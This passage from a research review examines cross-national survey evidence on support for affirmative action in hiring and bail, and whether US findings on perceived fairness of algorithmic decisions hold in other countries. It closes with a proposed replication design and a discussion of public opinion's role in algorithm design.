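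Respondents' prejudice against each group and their views of how disadvantaged it was accounted for the whole gap in support between the groups. Someone who was equally prejudiced against women and immigrants, and thought them equally disadvantaged, would be expected to support both rules equally. This fits Lima and colleagues' explanation of their US results, that people see different groups as vulnerable. But this is again only a correlation, and a person who dislikes a policy for immigrants may decide afterwards that immigrants do not need it.

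Freie Universität Berlin reports that in July 2021 the sociologist Céline Teney and her team asked 2,676 people in the German workforce about hiring for leadership positions. Respondents were more willing to favour women and people whose parents had no degree than people with an immigrant background or native East Germans. Hostility to foreigners cannot be the whole reason for the difference, since native East Germans also got less support.

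Möhring and Teney found much higher support in France than in Denmark or Germany, and none of the attitudes they measured could explain the difference. France and Germany also differed in the Gallup survey, where France had the highest support for giving priority to women among the ten Western European countries and Germany had the second lowest.

The French idea of *parité* could help to explain French support for preferring women in hiring, at least if people think about jobs as they do about elections. *Parité* treats equal numbers of men and women in public office as part of democracy, not as a favour to a weaker group. In an experiment with 2,677 people in France and the UK, Coffe, Saha and Weeks (2024) found that French respondents liked "parity" laws for election candidates better than "quotas", while the wording made no difference in the UK. *Parité* is a poor explanation of French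 support for preferring immigrants, because it has never covered them and French employers are ordinarily not allowed to record their ethnic origin.

Outside Europe, most comparisons concern ethnicity, race or caste. *Who Wants to Share?* (Stewart, Langer and Kuppens, 2024) introduces a collection of studies on nine places: Brazil, India, Kenya, Malaysia, Nigeria, Northern Ireland, South Africa, the United States and the Western Balkans. Support for government action to reduce inequality between groups was very high in Kenya and Nigeria, and considerably lower in the other seven.

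That contrast may be largely due to differences in the survey questions. The Kenyan and Nigerian surveys did not specify who would benefit, whereas the American one covered four policies for Black Americans. It is easy to support help for disadvantaged groups if you assume that your own is one of them. Stewart and colleagues warn that the measures differ too much to allow strong conclusions about the influence of each country's circumstances.

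Comparisons within a country are more reliable than comparisons between countries, because everyone answered the same questions. Students from higher castes were the least supportive of affirmative action in Indian universities. Nigerians who thought their ethnic group was poorer than others were more likely to want redistribution between groups. In both Kenya and Nigeria, people were more supportive if they thought a group's poverty was beyond its control, and in Kenya this belief could outweigh self-interest.

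Support for one kind of preference can reveal little about support for another. Nearly everyone in South Africa told Gallup that women should get priority. In focus groups, however, White middle-class South Africans showed little support for Black economic empowerment, the government's programme to increase Black ownership and management of companies. They attributed Black poverty to a psychology of dependence and placed themselves in the middle of the middle class. Focus groups cannot show how common such views are, but most people who held them could also have told Gallup that women should get priority.

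### Jobs, university places and bail

According to Stewart and colleagues, affirmative action is more controversial in employment than in education in both Malaysia and the United States. Surveys about affirmative action in universities may therefore overstate support for it in hiring.

In 2012 the AmericasBarometer, a survey of North and South America, asked whether universities should set aside places for students with darker skin, even if that meant excluding others. The wording is better than Gallup's in one way, because it includes the people who would lose places. But the question is of limited value here because it is old and does not concern jobs.

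*Non-Discrimination in Access to the Labour Market and its Support by Citizens* (Gerhards and Giesecke, 2024) examines attitudes to favouritism rather than affirmative action. Between December 2021 and July 2022, its survey asked people in 26 countries whether, when jobs are scarce, they would prefer men to women, family and friends to others, and members of their own ethnic group or religion to everyone else. The study scored 38,863 sets of answers from 1 to 6, where 6 means the strongest rejection of favouritism.

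The average score was 4.4. Chile, Latvia and Sweden scored highest, while the United States and the UK scored slightly below average, about the same as Ghana and Tunisia. India scored lowest and was the only country where people leaned towards favouritism.

Indians may be more willing than others to let group membership count in hiring, whoever benefits, which could explain why India came first in one survey and last in the other. Someone with that view could favour both women leaders and members of their own religion, whereas someone who thinks only qualifications should count would reject both preferences. The United States does not fit this explanation, because it was below average on rejecting favouritism and well below average on priority for women. The two surveys also had different respondents, and neither shows whether the same individuals would favour both.

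As in the Eurobarometer survey, most of the disagreement was within countries. Differences between countries made up about 10 percent of the variation. More educated and less religious people were more likely to reject favouritism, but richer people were not.

None of these surveys asked about bail. Their results also cannot substitute for a survey on bail, because Lima and colleagues found that even within one country, people judged preference differently in hiring and bail.

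### How the wording changes American answers

More Americans favour "affirmative action" than favour considering race in hiring. In a 2021 Gallup poll, 62 percent of US adults favoured affirmative action programmes for racial minorities. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, 74 percent said that employers should consider only qualifications when hiring and promoting, even if this led to less diversity, while 24 percent said that employers should consider race as well as qualifications. These answers can be consistent, because "affirmative action" also covers outreach and training. In the Pew survey, 75 percent also said it was important for employers to promote racial and ethnic diversity.

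Support for preferring women similarly differs between the general policy and a particular form of it. Bursztyn and colleagues ran another online experiment, in which 1,995 US participants imagined hiring for a leadership position. About 60 percent would give priority to a woman if the candidates were equally qualified, including nearly all supporters of the general policy and, judging from the figures, roughly a third of the other participants. Some of that third may take "priority" in the general policy to mean more than a tie-break. Others may be happy to prefer a woman themselves but not want the government to tell employers to.

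More than 70 percent of supporters in that experiment also signed a petition for policies that give women priority, and more than 60 percent agreed to donate part of a possible bonus to an organisation that campaigns for women leaders.

Personal advantage is one reason Americans disagree about preference in hiring. *Who supports affirmative action*, published by the German labour economics institute IZA, summarises an experiment by Sabrina Herzog and three other economists with a representative US sample. Participants decided whether to introduce a quota. Some belonged to an advantaged or disadvantaged group and had something to gain or lose, some belonged to one of these groups but had nothing at stake, and some belonged to neither.

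Comparing these participants separates self-interest from group loyalty, which ordinary polls cannot do. People were more likely to choose the quota if they expected to benefit from it, while loyalty to people like themselves mattered less. Support also depended on whether people thought a policy gave everyone equal chances or overcompensated the disadvantaged group. According to IZA, accurate information about a policy's effects could therefore change some minds, but not those of people who simply expect to lose from it.

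### Whether law shapes opinion or opinion shapes law

Law and opinion could be linked because a law can make a practice seem normal, or because voters can get the laws they already want. The countries whose hiring rules differ most are a reasonable place to look for such a link. The table ranks countries from most to least supportive of priority for women, based on Gallup answers. The differences among the last five countries are too small to matter.

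| Country | Rank among 60 countries | Main rules on women in companies in 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| India | 1 | At least one woman on the board of each listed company |
| South Africa | 2 | Larger employers had to set targets for groups that included women |
| Brazil | 19 | No quota for women in private companies |
| France | 25 | At least 40 percent of each sex on large companies' boards |
| Australia | 49 | Larger employers had to report on gender equality |
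| Canada | 50 | Numerical goals for federally regulated employers |
| Britain | 51 | Employers could use a tie-break |
| United States | 52 | No federal quota, but federal contractors had to set goals |
| Germany | 53 | At least 30 percent of each sex on the largest companies' supervisory boards |

Public opinion matches the law poorly. France and Germany both had board quotas, but support was far higher in France. Canada required some employers to pursue goals for women, while Britain left the matter to employers, yet opinion in the two countries was about the same. Brazil had no company quota for women, but opinion there was more favourable than in any European country in the table.

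Larger comparisons find a link between law and opinion. In the Eurobarometer survey, support for board quotas was somewhat higher in countries that already had a quota law, although this result depended on which other country characteristics the analysis took into account. Bursztyn and colleagues counted five legal protections for women workers, such as the right to work at night on the same terms as men and a ban on sex discrimination. Among countries with the same level of gender equality, each extra protection was associated with about 5 points more support for giving women priority.

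These protections concern equal treatment, not preference, and more than half of the countries had all five. The result is therefore little guide to how a quota law would affect opinion in a country like the United States. It is also unclear whether laws shape opinion or opinion shapes laws. The link with law was generally stronger for men's opinions than for women's, which could mean that laws change men's minds or that men have more say over which laws pass. Bursztyn and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations.

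Brazil is the best example in Stewart and colleagues of public opinion changing before policy. For much of the twentieth century, many Brazilians believed that slavery in their country had been gentle and that its races lived in harmony. The Black movement gradually persuaded people otherwise, and racial preferences in universities followed. This is a historical account, without polls from before and after, but the order of events makes it unlikely that the preferences caused the change in opinion.

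People are bad at guessing how many others support preference for women in hiring. Bursztyn and colleagues asked respondents to estimate this support among men and women in their own country. In the least equal third of countries, people underestimated men's support by 27 points and women's by 11. In the most equal third, they were nearly right about men but overestimated women's support by 12 points. In an experiment, 501 people in Texas guessed on average that about 27 percent of American men and 63 percent of American women were in favour, when the true figures were 38 and 45 percent. A politician who shares these beliefs might back a preference to please women voters even though most of them do not support it.

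Asking the same question before and after a law changes can help separate the effects of law and opinion. Bursztyn and colleagues repeated their US survey in November 2023, five months after the Supreme Court ended race-conscious university admissions, and found that support for giving women priority had hardly changed since 2020. This is only a rough test, because the ruling was about race and universities, and a five-point change could have gone undetected with about 500 people in each survey. South Africa's 2025 sector targets would make a better test because they apply directly to hiring and include women.

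## Whether findings from US residents hold in other countries

Studies of how people judge the fairness of algorithms have mostly surveyed Americans. A survey that asked the same questions in China, France, Japan and the United States found that people's choice of fairness measure depended more on their country than on their sex or religion, but the survey has serious flaws. Of the US results on affirmative algorithms, the dislike of programs that favour the privileged is the most likely to hold in other countries, and the racial divide over bail is among the least likely.

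### How much of the evidence is American

*Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 studies, 23 of which collected their data in the United States. Four covered several countries, five did not name a country, and the other seven came from Britain, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and China. Eleven concerned criminal justice, most prominently the risk scores that American courts use before trial, so the decision studied most is hard to compare across countries. The review included only studies in English, which may exaggerate the US share.

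Newer counts also found a reliance on Americans. *The methodology of studying fairness perceptions in Artificial Intelligence* (van Berkel, Sarsenbayeva and Goncalves, 2023) examined 200 papers from CHI and from FAccT, a conference on fairness in computer systems. Most relied on participants from the United States. *WEIRD FAccTs* (Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023) covered 128 FAccT papers, of which 63 percent used only Americans and 84 percent used only people from Western countries. The second count extends beyond opinion research because it includes papers that reuse old datasets, such as American court records.

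Research on attitudes to AI in general focuses less on the United States. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* covers 251 studies, of which 28 percent concern the United States and 10 percent compare several countries. But new studies of fairness in hiring still often include only US residents. For example, all 1,919 job seekers in the 2026 experiment *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* lived in the United States.

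### Four countries and four fairness measures

Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,000 people in each of the four countries, matched to the national population by age and sex. They explained four measures of fairness and tested whether people had understood them. Respondents then chose the most suitable measure for each of three scenarios. In one, a company hires sales staff from a pool with far more men than women. In another, a teacher gives an art award to pupils, some of whom have artists as parents. The third is about an award for male and female sales staff.

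Two of the measures were equal numbers and equal selection rates. The other two depend on who is qualified, which in the hiring scenario meant selling a lot after a year in the job. *Equal opportunity* requires the program to select the same share of qualified people from each group:

P(selected | qualified, group 1) = P(selected | qualified, group 2).

*Equalised odds* adds the same condition for unqualified people. The questionnaire illustrated all four measures with two groups of candidates. In one group, 20 of the 35 candidates were qualified, and in the other, 40 of the 70 were.

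| Measure | Fair selection from group 1 | Fair selection from group 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal numbers | 30 of 35 | 30 of 70 |
| Equal selection rates | 15 of 35 | 30 of 70 |
| Equal opportunity | 10 of the 20 qualified | 20 of the 40 qualified |
| Equalised odds | 10 of the 20 qualified, 5 of the 15 unqualified | 20 of the 40 qualified, 10 of the 30 unqualified |

An employer can check for equal numbers and equal selection rates as soon as it chooses whom to hire. To check for equal opportunity, it must wait until it knows which applicants were qualified, and it never learns how much the rejected applicants would have sold.

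French respondents most often chose equal numbers, the measure closest to a quota. Americans and Japanese most often chose equal opportunity. Chinese respondents' choices varied more between scenarios but leaned towards equalised odds. Men and women differed only slightly, and religion made little difference within any country. The Japanese answered much like the Americans, while the French differed from both, although Sasaki and colleagues had expected China to resemble Japan and France to resemble the United States. Findings from the United States may therefore not hold even in other Western countries.

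*A Meta-Analysis and Review About the (Un)Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, by Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, combined 21 business and management studies that had 7,818 participants in total. Reactions to algorithmic decisions varied between cultural regions, but not with the participants' age or the balance of men and women.

### Problems with the four-country survey

Many respondents did not understand the measures. Sasaki and colleagues analysed only the answers of people who got at least four of eight test questions right, which left 512 Chinese, 496 Japanese, 284 American and 241 French respondents. Even that standard was low, because someone who guessed on all eight four-option questions would have about an 11 percent chance of passing.

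The test also favored people who understood equal numbers, the simplest measure, because two of its eight questions concerned it. Someone who understood only that measure and guessed the other six answers would pass 47 percent of the time, and would then probably choose that measure. Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that the French may have picked equal numbers because it was the easiest measure or stood first in the list. Poor understanding can't be the whole explanation, though, since nearly as many Americans failed the test, and the Americans who passed preferred equal opportunity.

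In the English questionnaire as printed, the paragraph that should explain equal selection rates mistakenly repeats the explanation of equal numbers, including its example of 100 men and 100 women. The worked example that followed was correct, but anyone who relied on the paragraph would have got at least one test question wrong. If the American respondents saw this text, it may have lowered both their test scores and their support for equal selection rates. Respondents could also easily have missed the difference between equal selection rates and equalised odds, because both groups in the worked examples had the same proportion of qualified candidates, so the two rules produced the same totals, 15 and 30.

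Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the French like equal numbers because affirmative action in France aims for a balance of "genders and races in employment". This explanation is reasonable for sex, since France has quotas for company boards, but it is wrong for race. In a footnote, they themselves mention the French limits on ethnic data, which kept them from asking French respondents about their ethnicity.

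For the art award, 54 percent of French respondents chose the same measure as for hiring. Laws on women's representation would not explain that choice either, because the groups were the children of artists and the children of other parents. When the French respondents rated each measure separately, they did not rate equal numbers clearly above the others, which suggests a mild preference at most.

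American opinion is too unsettled to serve as a baseline for comparison. Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) surveyed 100 people, apparently also Americans, about predicting crime and skin cancer, and equal selection rates were the most popular measure. Their list of measures and the decisions they described differed from those in the survey by Sasaki and colleagues, and either difference could have changed the result. The Sasaki survey is therefore fair evidence that countries differ, but poor evidence of what the French or the Americans want from a hiring program. It did not cover bail or programs that deliberately favour a disadvantaged group.

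### Four ways a finding can fail to transfer

The simplest problem is a different mix of people. Lima and colleagues had a young and slightly liberal sample, and another country may have more conservatives or fewer graduates. Statisticians can correct for this by reweighting. They work out the average answer of each type of person in the sample, then combine the averages in the proportions found in the other country:

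predicted support = Σ (share of each type abroad × support among that type in the US).

The calculation assumes that people of the same type answer alike in every country, which can be badly wrong. In the Gallup survey of 60 countries, 45 percent of American women and 38 percent of American men supported giving women priority. Reweighting the American answers by sex can therefore only predict support between 38 and 45 percent, but actual support across countries ranged from 28 to 94 percent.

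Using more detailed types, such as by age and education, would widen the range of predictions without removing the assumption. A person's country often predicts their view better than their sex does. For example, only 35.3 percent of Polish women supported priority, compared with an average of 60.0 percent among men worldwide.

Reweighting cannot correct for people in different countries understanding "marginalised group" differently. Most of the Americans in the experiments thought of racial groups. An Indian might think of Dalits, and a Dane might think of older workers. When Kaya and Bogers surveyed 246 Danish job seekers, 30% said they had ever experienced discrimination or unfair treatment while looking for work, and they suspected age far more often than any other cause. The question was about their own experience, so the answers do not show whom Danes regard as marginalised. If people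 in two countries read the same sentence and picture different beneficiaries, they are judging different policies. No American in the experiments rated a program that favours Dalits, so reweighting their answers cannot show what Indians think of one.

A country's laws can affect what people there consider normal. The affirmative hiring program would probably be illegal in the United States, but Indian ministries routinely accept lower scores for reserved posts. In South Africa, where larger employers must pursue racial targets, people might instead be suspicious of the equal-treatment program, because it could look like a way of dropping the company's equity plan. It is uncertain how much the law influences opinion, however. In the Gallup survey, opinion on priority for women matched national law poorly, which suggests that many people either do not know the law or do not base their views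 on it.

Finally, this kind of bail decision may hardly exist in some other countries. Lima and colleagues explained bail even to their American participants, in case it was unfamiliar. Brazilian participants would be rating a kind of forecast that Brazil's courts may not use as grounds for a decision, and German participants might wonder why the judge needed a score at all. Their answers could reflect their opinion of American courts as much as their opinion of preferential treatment.

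One solution is to start with decisions that people know. Rasel, Amlan and colleagues (2025) chose ride-sharing, beauty filters, targeted advertising, educational recommendations and AI assistants for a survey in Bangladesh, which they describe in *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness*. They published the plan while still collecting answers and report no figures, so the paper is not evidence that Bangladeshis judge algorithms differently from Americans.

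### Which of the US results are likely to transfer

These are predictions, based mainly on the laws and surveys of the countries concerned.

| Result among US residents | Likely to hold abroad? |
| --- | --- |
| They preferred equal treatment to favouring the privileged | Yes, in most countries |
| They preferred favouring the marginalised to favouring the privileged in hiring | Probably, depending on the group |
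| They preferred equal treatment to favouring the marginalised in hiring | Probably in Denmark, doubtful in India and South Africa |
| They minded preference more in bail than in hiring | Unclear |
| Liberals and conservatives disagreed about hiring | In some countries, probably to a different degree |
| White and non-White people disagreed about bail | Not in that form |
| Reading about injustice did not change average ratings | Unclear |
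| They mostly named racial groups as marginalised | No |

The preference for equal treatment over favouring the privileged has the broadest support across countries. Gerhards and Giesecke found that people leaned against favouritism in hiring in every country studied except India, so the preference may be weaker there.

Americans are among the least supportive of giving women priority. If they still rate an affirmative hiring program above a discriminatory one, people in most other countries should too when the program helps women. This is less certain for programs that help other groups. Europeans were less willing to prefer immigrants than women, and in a country where most people dislike the beneficiaries, they could rate the affirmative program as low as the discriminatory one.

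Whether people would still prefer equal treatment to affirmative action in hiring depends more on the country. In Denmark, Kaya and Bogers interviewed 40 job seekers, employers, and recruiters and other staff of one recruitment company. Most would probably have agreed with the Americans. When asked what fairness meant, most said that candidates must be qualified and recruiters should then treat them equally. Only one person fully supported equal quotas for groups, though an employer's representative thought quotas might be necessary in some fields.

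Several Danes wanted a shortlist to reflect the pool of qualified people. One interviewee reasoned that if five of 25 qualified candidates are women, one in five of those contacted should be a woman. This view is close to equal opportunity, the measure that Americans chose most often in the four-country survey. Nearly half of the job seekers also mentioned diversity, so some people who ask for equal treatment may still dislike an all-male list. Forty interviews arranged through one company cannot show how common these views are among Danes.

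Nearly all Gallup respondents in India and South Africa said that women should get priority, so most of them probably would not rate a program that gives women priority well below one that does not. They still might, since people can support a policy as a necessary exception and consider equal treatment fairer. The result could also reverse for a program that favours a caste or a race.

The contrast between hiring and bail could hold in other countries if it comes from fear of crime, which exists in every country, but it may disappear if it comes from the way Americans think about race and prisons.

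A similar political divide probably exists in Europe, where support for board quotas was associated with support for redistribution. But "liberal" is a poor label to use there, because in much of Europe it can mean a supporter of free markets, who may well oppose quotas.

The finding of a racial divide over bail relies on a small number of non-White participants, so it needs to be confirmed in the United States before anyone looks for a similar divide abroad. One might appear between any heavily policed group, such as Roma in Bulgaria or Aboriginal people in Australia, and everyone else. White people are a small minority in South Africa, so comparing them with everyone else there would have little in common with the same comparison in the United States.

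Information about past injustice might have more effect where people know less about it. A French reader, who has seen few official figures on ethnic discrimination, might learn more from such a text than an American would.

### A test across countries

Lima and colleagues published their materials, data and analysis scripts, so other researchers could run the same experiment in another country. An exact replication would show whether the results differ there, but not why. The following design would separate the four problems.

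Researchers should choose countries that let them separate the effects of law from those of public opinion. France and Germany would be a useful pair because both have board quotas but public opinion differs. Canada and Britain would be another, since their rules differ but opinion is similar. India, South Africa and Brazil would add countries where strong preferences are lawful. Samples should match each population and include people without internet access, whom an online panel misses. Rasel and colleagues planned to include them by offering printed forms and spoken help, and set a minimum share of rural participants.

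Half of the participants in each country would read about "historically marginalised groups", as the Americans did. The other half would read about a named group, either women, who are a comparable group in every country, or a local group such as Dalits or Black Brazilians. All participants would also say how disadvantaged they think the group they read about is. If participants in two countries have different views about the unnamed groups but similar views about women, the likely reason is that they understand "marginalised" differently.

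The program would use a tie-break, a 5-point bonus or a quota, and participants would read who had decided on it and why. Half of them would also read one accurate sentence about what their country's law allows. If that sentence changes their ratings, knowledge of the law matters. The researchers should not make up a law, because participants might go on believing it after the study.

Hiring would be the main setting, because it exists everywhere. The bail scenario would describe how local courts decide on detention before trial, and the team would drop it in countries where no realistic version exists. Native speakers should check the translations in pilot interviews, and the survey should randomize the order of the answers so that no option is chosen more often because it is listed first.

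The team should also decide in advance what would count as the same result. A difference that is not statistically significant may only mean the sample was too small. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* uses an equivalence test to address this. Its researchers announced beforehand that they would treat a change of up to 5 percentage points in people's choices as negligible, then checked whether the whole 90 percent confidence interval lay inside that limit.

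For fairness ratings on a seven-point scale, half a point would be a reasonable limit on how much the gap between the equal-treatment and affirmative programs can differ between two countries and still count as the same. If the gap is truly the same in both, a study would need about 350 people per program in each country to have an 80 percent chance of showing that any difference is within that limit. This estimate is based on the spread of answers in the American experiments, where Lima and colleagues had about 150 people per program. Comparing political or ethnic divides between countries would take far more people, because the divides Lima and colleagues found were smaller than their experiments were designed to detect.

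### Whether public opinion should guide design

Even a perfect survey would leave open what designers should do with the answers. Starke and colleagues argue that designers need to understand when and why citizens see automated decisions as unfair, and favour keeping society involved in how algorithms work. The best argument for this is that a program usually cannot satisfy every fairness measure at once, so somebody has to choose between them, and engineers have no special authority to decide how many wrongful rejections an equal outcome is worth. Courts have a further reason to involve the public, because they act in its name and depend on people accepting their decisions.

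One objection is that people prefer rules that benefit them. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Systems* (2021) warns about this "outcome favorability" bias in users' feedback. In an experiment by Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), which Rasel and colleagues describe, people rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour, even if they had read that it was biased against some groups. In a poll about helping a minority, most respondents will not benefit from the help.

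People may also lack the knowledge to judge. Three quarters of the French respondents failed a lenient test on the measures they were about to choose between. Woodruff and colleagues (2018) held workshops and interviews with 44 Americans from marginalised groups. Most did not know that algorithms could be unfair, although most had experienced discrimination. This is a reason to explain the subject before asking for opinions, and workshops can explain it better than a short questionnaire.

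Prejudice, which helped explain Europeans' weaker support for preferring immigrants, is harder to deal with. A designer who followed public opinion on that point would give immigrants less help partly because people dislike them, which anti-discrimination law exists to prevent.

Lima and colleagues suggest that designers present affirmative algorithms in a way that stresses justice and plays down the preference for a group, since people's core beliefs are hard to change. This might win support, but that support would be weaker evidence of consent, because people would be approving a description that played down the part they object to. A company that wants the public's agreement should say how many points it adds and who loses a place as a result.

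Public opinion should count most when the law allows several options and people disagree about values, such as how much accuracy to give up for more equal results. Even then, rejected applicants and detained defendants should be consulted separately, because a national sample contains few of them. Public opinion should count much less in deciding whether a group needs protection. Polish women are far less likely than Indian women to support priority for women, but this does not show that Polish employers treat women any better.
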